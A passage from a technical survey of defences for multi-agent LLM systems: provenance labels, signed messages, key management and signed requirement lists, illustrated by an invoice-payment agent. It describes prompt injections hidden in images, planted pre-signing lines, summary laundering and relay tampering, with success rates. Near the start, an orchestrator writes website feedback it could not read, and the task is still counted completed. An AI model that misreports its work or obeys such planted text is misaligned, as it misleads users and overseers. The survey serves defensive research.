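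Utility scores can also hide poor work. In one published run, the user asked for feedback on two people's websites. The orchestrator's planning model could not read the sites, so it wrote the feedback in advance, praising one site for its clean design and the other for its engaging posts. The attack planted on the sites failed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the task as completed.

They don't report delay. The two rules are ordinary code, but handling hidden values can require extra model calls. In the same run, the Slack agent called a model three times to extract an email address, a name and the message text from its variables.

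### SafeFlow checks the whole path

Multi-CaMeL keeps hostile text out of instructions, but it doesn't check whether a series of reasonable steps is harmful as a whole. For example, one agent might read a configuration file, a second might extract an access token from it, and a third might email the token to an outsider, even though each step could be legitimate in some other job.

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by checking the path from source to sink across all the agents. It records the tasks, messages and tool calls as a graph, and labels protected sources, such as credentials, and dangerous sinks, such as outgoing messages. The source labels follow the data as agents pass it along or rewrite it. SafeFlow holds irreversible actions until it has examined the whole graph. It then blocks any action at the end of a forbidden path, and releases the others only if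 the task requires them and the user has authorised the target.

A language model assigns some of the labels and reconstructs what each agent was doing. The final decision follows fixed rules, but these can be applied only to what the model has recorded.

Dai and colleagues tested SafeFlow on 440 harmful workflows from four benchmarks. It reduced the attack success rate from 69.3% without a defence to 12.7%. The rate was 27.5% with the best rival defence, but that defence used only prompts and pending actions, while SafeFlow used the full record. Many of these tests involve a user who asks for something harmful, whereas multi-CaMeL's 0.0% is for planted instructions, so the two systems' rates are not comparable.

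One variation of the experiment directly tests whether labels need to cross agent boundaries. When only three of the seven label types could pass between agents, attack success rose from 12.7% to 22.8%, even though SafeFlow still recognised every dangerous sink. Attacks designed to hide or split the evidence succeeded 22.7% of the time. Planting a false authorisation where SafeFlow's own model would read it raised attack success only to 15.4%.

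Users completed about 91% of harmless tasks with SafeFlow, compared with 95% without it, and it wrongly flagged about 6%. It added an average of 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds to each harmful workflow. That delay is long for a conversation, but few people would mind it before a supplier payment.

However, SafeFlow's default policy would not have guarded the payment, because none of its seven labels covers money transfers. A 14-label version includes a label for transfers and requires the account, amount and authorisation to be validated. Across the benchmarks, this version cut attack success to 8.9% and raised false alarms from 5.9% to 7.4%.

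### A ledger that agents cannot edit

If an agent can choose which labels to present, an attacker who controls that agent can leave out any that would expose the attack. In *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026), the framework avoids this by keeping its own ledger of where values came from and which agents received them.

They developed the design for instructions hidden in images. An attacker embeds text in the pixels or metadata of a logo in an email signature. Software that scans email for suspicious wording finds none, because the instruction only becomes text when one of the agent's tools decodes the image. Trackers that label text as it enters the system can miss it. Decode-time provenance binding therefore adds the untrusted label when the decoding tool runs:

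1. A tool on a registered list, such as an image-to-text reader, decodes the content.
2. The framework labels the result as untrusted and records it in the ledger.
3. If one agent sends the result to another, the framework records that the second agent's conversation now contains untrusted data.
4. Before a critical call, the framework traces the arguments back through the ledger. It blocks the call if any argument has an untrusted origin, or if the agent's conversation contains untrusted data that nobody has cleared.

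In one test, a compromised orchestrator attached a genuine "trusted" label from an unrelated file to a call that exported secrets. A checker that relied on the attached label allowed the call, but the framework blocked it because the ledger recorded that the orchestrator had also received the decoded instruction. The design also adds an authentication code to each label so that a checker on another machine, without the ledger, can detect a forged label.

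Yocam and colleagues tested 24 hidden instructions. All 24 worked without a defence, and 15 got past a keyword scanner. Decode-time binding blocked all of them, but so did a basic tracker without the ledger or authentication codes, which help only when a compromised agent tampers with the labels. Because the test bed was so small, the result mainly shows that the mechanism works as designed.

It is much faster than SafeFlow because it needs no model calls. The cryptography takes about 17 microseconds per critical call. The full check takes about 0.07 milliseconds with ten dependencies to trace and 6.6 milliseconds with a thousand. An ordinary tool call in the same system takes about 11 milliseconds.

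In the tests, the framework blocked one of three legitimate tasks, an authorised payment that used an invoice number read from an image. The payment succeeded once the framework had an audited way for a person or a policy to mark that number as trusted. The purchasing assistant would need this clearance for almost every invoice, because its job is to pay amounts that come from outside documents. The list of decoders also has to be complete. When a decoder was not registered, the framework treated its output as trusted and the attack succeeded, so a PDF reader missing from the list could let the grey line through.

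### Shared memory and files

Multi-CaMeL, SafeFlow and decode-time binding work only if every channel between agents passes through the framework. In a simple example from Yocam and colleagues, one agent decodes an instruction and sends it to a second. The framework blocks the second agent's critical call if the message went through it, but offers no protection otherwise. SafeFlow fails similarly when its graph is missing a link, because it then cannot connect a file being read to an email being sent.

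Provenance is easier to track in messages because the framework usually carries them already. But the invoice reader could also save the supplier's details to a shared folder, and the payments agent could open that file the next day without any message passing between them. The framework has to store the label when the first agent writes the file and restore it when the second agent reads it. If the invoice reader can run shell commands, the framework must also track files that those commands copy or rename, or block the invoice reader from the shared folder.

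Multi-CaMeL doesn't cover this case yet. Its proof applies to a tree of agents in which each child has one parent and agents communicate only through calls and replies. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave shared memory, message queues and direct conversation between peers to future work. Even letting a child remember earlier calls requires care, because its memory may contain untrusted results that a later planning model would read.

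*Compaction Laundering (2026)* shows that a summary can erase this distinction. Coding agents often condense a long conversation into a summary and continue from it. The experimenters planted a rule against touching a certain folder, gave the resulting summary to a fresh agent, and set it a task that required editing a file in that folder. The agent's plan avoided the file in 98% of runs when the rule had come from the user and 92% when it had come from a tool's output, compared with 6% when there was no rule. An attacker could use this to make a reviewing agent skip a file that contains a backdoor.

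The framework has to record a memory's source when an agent writes it, as *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out. Checking the wording later won't recover the source. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes storing each memory with a platform-maintained record of its source, trust level and history of changes, and consulting that record before risky actions. To limit over-labelling, *AgentKernel* (2026) labels each entry separately. It also keeps memories private to one agent unless someone explicitly authorises sharing.

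If 20 agents can all talk directly to one another, the framework has 190 links to monitor, compared with 20 if they communicate through a central orchestrator. But the central layout causes more over-labelling. Gregory and colleagues simulated five working agents on a task of 20 calls, four of them sensitive, and found that the share of calls affected was about five percentage points higher than in the ideal layout. They assumed that an orchestrator takes on the label of everything it relays. Passing values that the orchestrator's planning model cannot read, as multi-CaMeL does, should prevent some of this over-labelling.

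No framework can monitor every channel when the agents belong to different companies. For example, a supplier's agent might send a purchasing company an account number with a high trust score, but the purchasing company cannot see how the supplier's system produced the score. Sending the evidence for the score could expose the supplier's internal conversations. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) concludes that a system should refuse to act on such a signal if it cannot assess the signal for itself.

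## Signing messages between agents

Signing each message lets the recipient detect if someone changes an account number on its way from the invoice reader to the orchestrator, or sends the payments agent an order in the orchestrator's name. A provenance label can show that the number came from the invoice, but it doesn't protect against either attack. The mathematics of signing is well established, so most of the work is deciding what to sign, what the recipient checks and who holds the keys.

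### One signed message

Suppose the orchestrator has the right account and orders the payment. The framework puts the order into a record with fixed fields:

```
sender:     orchestrator
recipient:  payments-agent
task:       invoice-318
time:       2026-10-07 09:14:05 UTC
number:     58
content:    pay $4,200 to the account ending 2210
```

The message then goes through these steps:

1. The orchestrator's model writes the content, and framework code fills in everything else. A model that could write its own sender field could claim to be another agent.
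2. The framework converts the record to a canonical form, so that the same record always produces the same bytes.
3. It signs those bytes with the orchestrator's private key, which no model can read, and attaches the signature.
4. On the receiving side, framework code looks up the orchestrator's public key in a registry and verifies the signature.
5. It checks that the message is addressed to the payments agent, belongs to an open task, is recent, and has a number it has not seen before.
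6. It checks that the orchestrator has permission to order this payment.
7. Only then does the payments agent's model read the message.

Each check catches a different change:

| What goes wrong | Check that catches it |
|---|---|
| Someone on the network changes 2210 to 7745 | Signature |
| An impostor signs an order as "orchestrator" with its own key | Signature, because the registry holds a different key |
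| Someone sends a genuine order a second time | One-time number |
| Someone holds an order back for two days, then delivers it | Time |
| Someone redirects an order from the test system's payments agent to the real one | Recipient |
| The invoice reader signs a payment order with its own valid key | Sender's permission |

These checks don't reveal a message that never arrives, but if the messages are numbered in sequence, the recipient will notice the gap when the next one comes.

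*Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) describes a commercial system that applies similar checks to tool calls as well as messages. The signature on a call also covers the identifier of the policy that governs it, so an attacker cannot substitute a more lenient policy. The receiver combines the caller's policy with the tool's own and applies the stricter limit wherever they differ. The tool then signs its result, so the caller can check, for example, that a report of a completed payment came from the payment tool.

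A companion paper, *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026), also links each message to the one that led to it. The signature is

*s* = Sign(*sk*, *H*(text ‖ id ‖ parent ‖ policy ‖ metadata))

where *H* is a hash, ‖ joins the fields together, and "parent" identifies the earlier message. Every message also carries the user's original request with its signature. The payments agent's side of the framework could therefore compare "pay $4,200 to the account ending 2210" with the employee's own "please pay this", and a model could score how far the two have drifted apart.

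#### The same bytes on both sides

Signatures need a canonical form for the same reason that approval hashes do. For example, standard tools in Rust and Python order fields differently, according to the code notes for Docs.rs' *car-a2a 0.6.0*, a library for connecting agents. RFC 8785, a public standard, fixes the field order, spacing and number format. It doesn't specify whether to include a field that has only its default value, so the two sides need a rule for that too.

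#### Recognising a repeated message

Rajagopalan and Rao number messages in increasing order, and the receiver rejects any message whose number is not higher than the last one it processed. This requires very little memory. But if two messages travel in parallel and number 59 arrives first, the receiver will reject number 58 as a replay. Random numbers avoid that problem, but the receiver must store each one until the message is too old to pass the time check. The stored numbers must also survive a restart, or an attacker could resend a payment order afterward.

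Repeated messages can be legitimate. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide to the Agent2Agent protocol, notes that agents sending notifications must attempt delivery at least once and may deliver duplicates. If the payments agent receives the same order twice, it should return the result of the first payment without paying again.

Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, tested replay and tampering without a language model. They tried to reuse a one-time key, alter one byte of a session token, overwrite the user's recorded request, and sign more often than the session allowed. They made 20 attempts at each, and all 80 failed. For every type of attack, the average refusal took less than five milliseconds. This is the expected result when the code is correct, because the checks compare numbers and an attacker cannot change the outcome through persuasion.

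### Keeping the key away from the model

A private key in an agent's conversation could leak through anything the agent writes. Moving the key to a file may not help much, because the tools an agent runs usually have the same file access as the agent. Sambrook and Sovio cite a case from early 2026 in which a prompt injection in an email extracted private keys from OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework, in under five minutes. Software vaults keep keys out of ordinary files, but a key still enters the computer's memory when a program uses it.

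A hardware keystore generates the private key inside a separate chip and returns only signatures. In Sambrook and Sovio's tests, agents followed planted instructions to read out a private key in 8 of 36 attempts when the key was in an ordinary file. With the keystore, there was no file to read and all 36 attempts failed. However, a keystore signs whatever an authorised program submits. Without further checks, agents still followed planted text and signed the wrong document in 16 of 72 attempts.

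The same caution applies to giving each agent its own key. If all three purchasing agents run in one process that holds their keys, anyone who takes over the process can sign as any of them. Rajagopalan and Rao's guarantees depend on the assumption that attackers cannot alter the checking code or the central registry. A company that lets agents run arbitrary commands on the machine that holds the keys would probably violate that assumption.

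### Shared keys, signatures and encrypted connections

If all three purchasing agents share one secret key, the recipient cannot tell which of them wrote a message. Giving each pair of agents its own key fixes this, but the number of keys grows quickly, from three for three agents to 190 for 20. With signatures, each agent needs only one key pair, so 20 agents need 20 key pairs.

A key shared by two agents also cannot prove which of them wrote a message. If $4,200 goes to the wrong account, the payments agent's log may contain an order attributed to the orchestrator, with a valid code, but the payments agent holds the same key and could have written the order itself. With a signature, an auditor could confirm that the order came from someone who held the orchestrator's private key. Rajagopalan and Rao's formula permits either a shared secret or a private key, but their claim that senders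 cannot later deny their messages holds only for a private key that nobody has stolen.

Inside one company, where the same framework runs both ends, a shared-key code may be enough if it covers the right data. In Sambrook and Sovio's session protocol, each call carries a code computed over the call's one-time number. This shows that the caller holds the session key and that the call is new, but the code doesn't cover the call's arguments. Their system separately compares the document's hash with one the operator approved in advance. For a payment order, it is simplest to compute the code or signature over the entire record.

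Companies already protect most network traffic with TLS, the encryption used for secure web pages. In ordinary TLS, the server proves its identity with a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client does too, so the orchestrator and the payments agent could each verify the other's identity. Like a signature, TLS detects changes to data in transit. It also keeps the data secret, which a signature does not.

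TLS protection lasts only as long as the connection. *MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that communicate through a gateway or message broker run by another company. The orchestrator has one encrypted connection to the broker, and the broker has another to the payments agent, so the broker can read the order and change 2210 to 7745 while both connections still appear secure. TLS also doesn't protect an order while it waits in a queue overnight, or when an investigator finds it in a log a month later. A signature stays with the record in all these cases, so systems with relays should use both TLS and signatures. When two agents connect directly and nobody needs evidence afterwards, mutual TLS provides most of what a signature would.

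### What Agent2Agent signs

Version 1.0 of Agent2Agent, released in March 2026, defines a signature for the Agent Card, the file in which an agent describes itself, but not for the messages that agents exchange.

The card is worth protecting because a client reads it before it has any other reason to trust the agent. According to AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation of a framework that supports the protocol, someone who alters a card could redirect calls to another server, remove a login requirement or advertise abilities the agent lacks. To check a card, the client does the following:

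1. It sets the signatures aside and puts the rest of the card into canonical form under RFC 8785.
2. It reads the signature's header, which identifies the key and may give a web address for the public key.
3. It fetches the key and verifies the signature over the canonical card.
4. It decides whether it trusts the owner of that key.

Step 4 is easy to forget. An attacker can write a card for a fake payments agent, sign it with a new key and publish the matching public key on the attacker's own site. The first three steps will succeed. Ghumare writes that signing "fixes card integrity" and "does not fix identity". The protocol has no standard registry of which key belongs to which company, so the client needs its own list of trusted keys or issuers.

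Signing and verification are both optional. Under the A2A specification, agent cards "may" carry signatures and clients "should" verify any they find, according to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a vendor's guide. In AG2, a developer has to turn on signing and verification separately. An attacker may therefore be able to strip the signature from a card unless the client requires one.

A2A relies on the connection to secure messages. *A2A Protocol*, an unofficial summary of version 1.0, says that production systems must use encrypted web connections and that servers must authenticate every request. The credentials travel in the header of the web request, outside the message. In Ghumare's examples, the message contains a role, an identifier and text, while the header carries a bearer token, which anyone who holds it can use.

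Suppose a supplier's agent sends the purchasing company its bank details through a broker. The broker can change the account number and pass the request on with valid credentials, and nothing in the message will reveal the change. The protocol's data model allows extensions, so two companies could agree to add signatures, but few seem to do anything similar yet. *HDP* (2026) cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, which surveyed 30 deployed agent systems and found only one, ChatGPT Agent, that cryptographically signed its requests.

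### Issuing, replacing and withdrawing keys

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, designed a system in which users register their agents with a central service called the Provider:

1. A user proves their identity to the Provider, using an external service that confirms they are human.
2. The user creates keys for an agent and signs its details, including its network address and the device it runs on. The Provider signs the details as well.
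3. The user sets a contact policy, which lists the agents that may start a conversation with this one. The agent also gives the Provider a supply of public one-time keys.
4. When another agent wants to make contact, the Provider checks the policy and hands over one of the one-time keys.
5. The two agents use that key to derive a secret that only they share. The receiving agent creates an access token, encrypts it with the secret and sends it to the caller.
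6. The caller attaches the token to each later request. The token has an expiry time and a maximum number of requests, after which the caller has to go back to the Provider.

In the purchasing assistant, the payments agent's contact policy could allow contact only from the orchestrator. A hijacked invoice reader could not then obtain a token for the payments agent, whatever it wrote.

The user can deactivate an agent at any time, which prevents other agents from finding it through the Provider. But agents communicate directly after step 5, so a token already in use should keep working until it expires or reaches its limit. If tokens last an hour, a compromised agent may have up to an hour of access left. Shorter-lived tokens reduce that time but require agents to contact the Provider more often. Syros and colleagues tested the system on scheduling meetings, filing expense reports and writing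 documents together, and report little overhead and no loss in completed tasks.

SAGA controls which agents may contact which others, but relies on TLS to protect the messages themselves. It also assumes that every agent can be reached directly at a public internet address, which rules out relays, where signed messages are most needed. A company that uses relays would have to add message signatures, and could distribute the public keys through the Provider's registry.

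Rajagopalan and Rao's system gives each session new keys that expire automatically, so replacing keys requires no separate procedure and a stolen key is useful for only one session. Receivers look up public keys in a central registry, where an administrator can withdraw a key immediately. This is faster than waiting for a token to expire, if receivers don't keep using old copies of the keys. However, agents cannot check new senders while the registry is down.

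Old public keys have to remain available after they expire, or nobody will be able to verify last year's payment orders. They need dates too. A thief who steals a key in October could sign an order and date it September, before the company withdrew the key. The recipient therefore needs its own record of when each message arrived. Rajagopalan and Rao use a hash chain for this kind of record:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁* ‖ stateᵢ ‖ sequenceᵢ)

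Each entry's hash includes the hash of the entry before it, so slipping a backdated order into September would change every hash that follows.

### Comparing copies without any keys

Lun and colleagues designed MIRROR to detect tampering by relays without giving every agent a key. The sender transmits the same message over several routes, such as different brokers or gateways, and the receiver accepts the version that most routes deliver.

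With five routes, three carry the full message and its SHA-256 hash, and the other two carry only the hash. If at least three routes deliver the same hash, the receiver accepts a full message that matches it. Otherwise it rejects everything. An attacker who controls two routes can change 2210 to 7745 in an order and compute a matching hash, but the other three routes still deliver the original hash, so the receiver accepts the original order. An attacker who controls three routes can always get the altered message accepted.

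In tests on coding tasks, attacks never succeeded when the attacker controlled one or two of the five routes, and always succeeded with three or more. Lun and colleagues say this result follows from the design and serves as a check on their program.

The protection depends on whether the routes are independent. Five routes through one provider offer no protection against that provider. Splitting them two, two and one among three providers protects against any one of the three, but not against two together. Two providers might also rent servers from the same company without the sender knowing. The experiments didn't test independence, because all the routes shared one backend.

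Ordinary breakdowns reduce the number of compromised routes the system can tolerate. If one of the five routes is down, an attacker who controls two others can prevent a majority and block the message. Using several routes also reduces privacy, because three intermediaries now see the full payment order instead of one.

MIRROR uses no extra model tokens. A language model that inspected each message for signs of tampering used 35 times as many tokens in one deployment, and wrongly blocked up to 44.2% of legitimate outputs in other tests. Lun and colleagues didn't measure the delay from waiting for a message to arrive by several routes. They recommend signatures wherever a company can already manage keys. That seems right for the purchasing assistant, because managing three key pairs is easier than finding five independent ways to deliver a message inside one company, and MIRROR leaves no evidence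 of who sent an order.

### Signing combined with provenance

A signature can protect a provenance label on its way to another agent. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested a six-agent system in which every message carried a cryptographically protected record of its origin, and the receiving agent verified this record before acting. They report that this combination reduced successful injections between agents by 91%.

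They also tested three other defences: cleaning text as it passes between agents, giving each agent only the tools its role requires, and watching messages for unusual patterns. With all four in place, the success rate across 14 types of attack fell from 31.2% to 4.2%.

The 91% reduction is hard to interpret because Paul and Nandy's workshop slides give neither the number of trials nor the baseline success rate of inter-agent injections, and they don't report signing and provenance separately. Provenance probably accounts for much of the reduction, because the invoice reader signs the message with its own valid key even when it passes on the attacker's account number. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) found that signing gave no protection against a line planted before the orchestrator signed. Signing would instead stop a compromised agent or relay from forging the record of origin.

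Rajagopalan and Rao's tests also suggest that policy checks stop more kinds of attack than cryptography does. In 174 test cases, their system blocked every attack and no legitimate operation, but the cases were their own, and Rajagopalan works for the company behind the system. They sorted the attacks into 11 patterns. They credit the policy check with stopping ten of these and the cryptographic design with stopping only one, in which an attacker takes over a session.

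### Delay and upkeep

Signing in software is fast. Rajagopalan and Rao measured it on an ordinary computer with eight processor cores and 16 GB of memory, using a common elliptic-curve method. Creating a signature took about 102 microseconds, verifying one took about 89, and adding an entry to the hash chain took less than 15. The purchasing assistant sends four messages between agents for each invoice, so signing and verifying all of them would take less than a millisecond, compared with the 50 to 500 milliseconds they estimate for a single call to a language model or remote service.

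The surrounding checks added a little more time. Fetching a policy took between 5 and 300 microseconds, depending on where the system stored it, and the complete check of a local tool call took less than a millisecond. If a language model also reviewed the message, the review added 150 to 500 milliseconds.

A physical security chip can be far slower. Sambrook and Sovio used RSA-2048, an older signature method, and compared a software keystore with an Infineon TPM 2.0, a type of small security chip found in many computers. One signature took about 1 millisecond in software and about 341 milliseconds on the chip. They then had several agents sign at once through the same keystore. These times include the session and permission checks around each signature:

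| Agents signing at once | Software keystore, average | Physical chip, average | Failed calls on the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 ms | 1.3 s | 0 of 5 |
| 5 | 61 ms | 6.0 s | 0 of 25 |
| 10 | 77 ms | 10.9 s | 1 of 50 |
| 20 | 168 ms | 31.1 s | 67 of 100 |

The chip handles one request at a time, so the agents had to queue. With 20 agents, some signatures took almost three minutes, and most calls failed because the five-minute session tokens expired while the agents waited. Longer tokens would have prevented many of the failures but would have given a compromised agent more time.

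These results come from one chip model and one signature method, and larger keystores built for servers may perform much better. Sambrook and Sovio intend their design for occasional, valuable signatures, such as those on legal documents or software releases. A system that signs every message could keep a long-term key in the chip and use it only to certify short-lived keys held in software, which would then sign the messages. An attacker might steal a short-lived key, but it would soon expire.

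Signing needs no model tokens, because framework code does all of it. Maintaining the keys is the larger burden, and Lun and colleagues give it as their reason for looking for an alternative. Someone has to issue a key to every new agent, store it safely, replace it on schedule and withdraw it when something goes wrong. Rajagopalan and Rao give each agent and each tool its own key pair, so a company with 20 agents and ten tools per agent would have 220 pairs. That is too many to manage by hand, so their system issues them automatically when an agent or tool registers. Connecting it to each of nine existing agent frameworks took 200 to 500 lines of code.

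Sambrook and Sovio warn that if an agent can run commands on a computer where an employee's ordinary programs use the same key as the agent, it can get signatures through those programs and bypass every check. Employees and agents therefore need separate keys.

Mistakes in maintaining keys and clocks mostly cause the system to refuse legitimate work. If the payments agent's clock runs ten minutes fast, it may reject every order as too old. If an administrator withdraws the orchestrator's key while signed orders are still in a queue, those orders will fail. During a planned key replacement, the payments agent should therefore accept both the old and new keys for a short time. A stolen key, however, has to stop working at once, even if some invoices go unpaid until someone resends the orders.

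## What a valid signature does not prove

A signed order to pay the attacker's account ending 7745 verifies just as well as one to pay the supplier's account ending 2210. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, calls it a category error to assume that cryptographic correctness implies semantic correctness.

The orchestrator can also drop one of the user's conditions, such as paying only if the invoice matches the purchase order, and every later signature then protects an instruction that lacks that condition. *Signed but Not Safe* tests a remedy in which code signs a list of the user's requirements and then checks the final decision against it. The researchers preregistered their main hypotheses and analysis before running any model, but added some parts of the study after seeing the first results.

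### A signed list of requirements

The test system has an orchestrator, two workers and a merger. Only the orchestrator reads the user's request. Each worker proposes part of the decision, and the merger combines the proposals.

One request asks the system to decide three settings for access to company computers. It contains two mandatory rules, such as "If 'security_review' is 1, then 'vendor_vpn' must be 0." It also contains preferences that pull against the rules, a withdrawn draft of a rule and some irrelevant sentences. The system handles it as follows:

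1. The orchestrator's model copies each requirement word for word and translates it into a rule that code can evaluate.
2. Code drops any entry whose quotation does not appear in the request or whose rule is not valid.
3. Code adds a task identifier and a one-time number, and signs the result, which the researchers call a requirement manifest.
4. Code on the receiving side verifies the signature before the workers start. If verification fails, the system stops.
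5. Code evaluates every rule on the merger's decision. If the decision breaks one, the merger gets a single chance to correct it, and after a second failure the system refuses to act.

For the purchasing assistant, the employee's condition could become the rule "invoice total = order total".

The researchers compared this system with one that used the same list unsigned, and with one that put the requirements in structured messages and had no check at all. They counted a decision as unsafe if the system carried it out even though it broke at least one of the user's original requirements. Their main model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, which they ran on 48 tasks in each condition:

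| Condition | Unsafe: structured messages | Unsafe: unsigned list | Unsafe: signed list | Signed system refused to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 56.2% | 14.6% | 14.6% | 39.6% |
| A relay weakens or removes a requirement | 91.7% | 79.2% | 0.0% | 97.9% |
| A false tool result tells a worker that the user revised a requirement | 64.6% | 14.6% | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| A false note tells the merger that a requirement is only advisory | 52.1% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 41.7% |

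Across the three attacks, unsafe decisions fell from 69.4% with structured messages to 9.0% with the signed list.

### The signature and the rule check

Those percentages correspond to 100 unsafe decisions in 144 attacked runs with structured messages, 51 with the unsigned list and 13 with the signed list. Writing out the rules and checking them in code therefore prevented 49 of the 87 unsafe decisions avoided, and the signature prevented the other 38.

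All 38 were cases of tampering in transit. The attacker replaced both the quotation and the rule in the unsigned list, so the code checked the merger's decision against the forged rule and found nothing wrong. When the list was signed, the code rejected the altered version before any worker started, and the number of such cases fell to zero. The researchers point out that this result follows from the design. An attacker who can alter messages can still stop the signed system from working, since it refused to act in 97.9% of the tampered runs and completed none of them correctly.

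The rule check also worked mainly by turning many wrong decisions into refusals. It did not produce more correct decisions. With no attack, the system decided correctly in 43.8% of runs whether it used structured messages or the signed list. For a $4,200 payment, a refusal is better than a wrong decision, because an employee can sort out a refusal more easily than recover money from a stranger.

A language model was a worse checker than the code. Of 61 first decisions that broke a requirement, the code flagged 78.7%, and a model with the same information flagged 59.0%. The model also raised more false alarms. When a model decided whether to block decisions based on structured messages, 52.1% of the tampered runs still ended in an unsafe decision. That model, too, checked decisions against the altered requirements.

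Two other models gained less from the list. With structured messages and no attack, gpt-oss-20b made unsafe decisions in 2.8% of runs and gemma-4-12b in 8.3%. With the signed list, these rates rose to 11.1% and 16.7%, because the orchestrator sometimes wrote a wrong rule and the code then enforced it. For 8 of 36 tasks, gpt-oss-20b produced no usable list, and its rate of correct decisions dropped from 97.2% to 63.9%. Signing still cut the two models' unsafe decisions under tampering from 83.3% and 100% to zero.

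For models that rarely forget a requirement, the argument for the signed list is that it prevents tampering. But signing the structured message itself should also prevent tampering, without the errors that come from translating requirements into rules. The study did not test signed structured messages, so it does not show that the list is worth the extra work for these models.

### One line before the signature

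The remaining unsafe decisions came from mistakes in the list. When the researchers gave the Qwen3-8B system a perfect list, it made no unsafe decisions under any attack, and its rate of correct decisions without an attack rose from 43.8% to 60.4%. The most common mistake was treating a preference as mandatory, which Qwen3-8B did in 54 of 139 entries. This mostly causes needless refusals and is less dangerous than omitting or weakening a requirement.

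An attacker can cause that kind of mistake deliberately. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers added one line to the text that the orchestrator reads before it writes the list. The line withdrew a requirement, reworded it or told the orchestrator to leave it out. This is pre-signing injection, and the signature offered no protection against it:

| Model | Unsafe with signed list, no attack | Unsafe with signed list, planted line | Unsafe with structured messages, planted line |
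|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% | 79.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% | 72.2% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% | 97.2% |

Every unsafe decision the signed system made under this attack came from a list that was already corrupt when the code signed it. Requiring exact quotations did not help, because the planted line was in the text the orchestrator received, so a quotation of that line matched.

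The purchasing assistant could fail in the same way. Suppose the employee forwards the supplier's email and writes above it, "pay this only if it matches the purchase order", but the email says that the order check has been withdrawn. If the orchestrator leaves the condition off the list, the framework signs the list without it, and the payments agent has no reason to look for a purchase order.

#### Checking the list before signing it

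The researchers drafted eight requirements for the step between writing the list and signing it, and built a gate in code that applies six of them. The gate requires each entry to quote a sentence containing a word of obligation, such as "must" or "only". It also searches the user's request for all such sentences and blocks signing if the list omits one.

In a test on the recorded runs, with no new model calls, the gate blocked every unsafe decision caused by a planted line in all three models. It also refused 45.8% of legitimate requests with Qwen3-8B, 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% with gemma-4-12b.

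The refusal figures overstate the harm done. Of the 22 legitimate requests that the gate refused with Qwen3-8B, seven would have led to an unsafe decision, 11 had failed or ended in refusal anyway, and only four would have ended correctly. The share of all requests completed correctly fell by 8.3 percentage points with Qwen3-8B, 2.8 with gpt-oss-20b and not at all with gemma-4-12b.

All 76 unsafe cases that the gate caught failed the check for missing sentences. Labelling which text came from the user and which was forwarded changed none of the gate's decisions. This should not count against provenance labels in general, because the experiment used only three fixed attack sentences and the legitimate requests contained no forwarded text.

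The researchers acknowledge that the zero is a best case. They wrote the gate after seeing the attacks and took some of its word lists from the attack sentences. An attacker who chose other words might therefore get through. The gate would also miss an entry that quotes the VPN rule correctly but translates "must be 0" as "must be 1".

The draft also recommends showing the user any requirement that authorises an irreversible action before the list is signed. The researchers did not test this. The user would be comparing a few short conditions with a request they had just written, which is probably easier than judging a payment call several minutes later.

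#### Tokens and limits of the study

The signed list used 1.25 times as many tokens as structured messages with Qwen3-8B, averaged over all conditions. The ratio was higher without an attack, at 1.51, because tampered runs stop early and bring the average down. Both figures include tokens from a language-model checker that the researchers ran only for comparison. The unsigned list, which had no such checker, had a ratio of 1.18 on average and 1.22 without an attack. A deployed signed version should use about as many tokens as the unsigned list. The extra tokens come from repeating the list in later prompts and from correcting decisions. The rule check takes microseconds.

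The tasks were small and synthetic, with three settings and two rules that can be written exactly as formulas, unlike an instruction such as "use your judgement about late invoices". The three main models were small too. GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, was just as vulnerable in an exploratory test on 12 tasks, where one planted line raised its rate of unsafe decisions with the signed list from 8.3% to 75.0%. The researchers tested no flagship model, and a stronger orchestrator might ignore such a blunt line.

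### Evidence that an agent cannot write

Agents also tell one another what has happened, for example that the tests passed or that the finance director approved a payment. A valid signature proves that the sender made the claim, but the claim may be false if the sender is compromised or mistaken. A possible remedy is to have something other than the agent record the event.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a system in which the framework runs each tool call and creates a receipt with hashes of the input and output. The framework adds an authentication code made with a secret key that the model never sees, so the model cannot produce a valid receipt for a call that never took place. But a receiver needs the same key to check the code, so these receipts are unsuitable for sharing with another company.

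Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, proposes Proof-Carrying Messages, which any receiver can check with public keys. They rely on a signer, a separate service that holds the keys and keeps a log that agents cannot write to:

1. An agent that wants to call a tool first asks the signer, which records whether it allows the call. If the call needs a person's approval, the signer records the answer.
2. For important calls, a separate executor runs the tool and reports the result to the signer. If the agent runs the tool itself, the signer marks the result as the agent's own report.
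3. When the agent sends a message, it attaches the log records that support each claim, and the signer signs the whole message.
4. The receiver checks the signature and the records without contacting anyone, and gives each claim one of three results: proven, unproven or failed.

The attached records have to come from the real log. The signer hashes each record, combines the hashes in pairs until one hash covers the whole log, and signs that hash. The sender can then show that a record is in a log of *n* records by supplying at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ other hashes, or 20 for a million records.

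A claim is proven only if a record from someone other than the agent establishes exactly what the claim states. If the only support is the agent's own word, the claim is unproven, and the receiver can treat it as testimony. A claim fails if it is malformed, its evidence does not pass verification, or no record supports it.

Matching records to claims is the difficult part. An agent chooses the names of its own calls, so it could name a harmless file read "refund-81-approved", get a person to approve it, and then cite the approval of "refund-81-approved". Ghosh therefore requires three linked records: the approval, the question the person answered, and the call the question was about. The receiver can also require that the approved call match the current request. An earlier version left that comparison to the receiver, and in testing it accepted a $5 approval in support of a $50 request.

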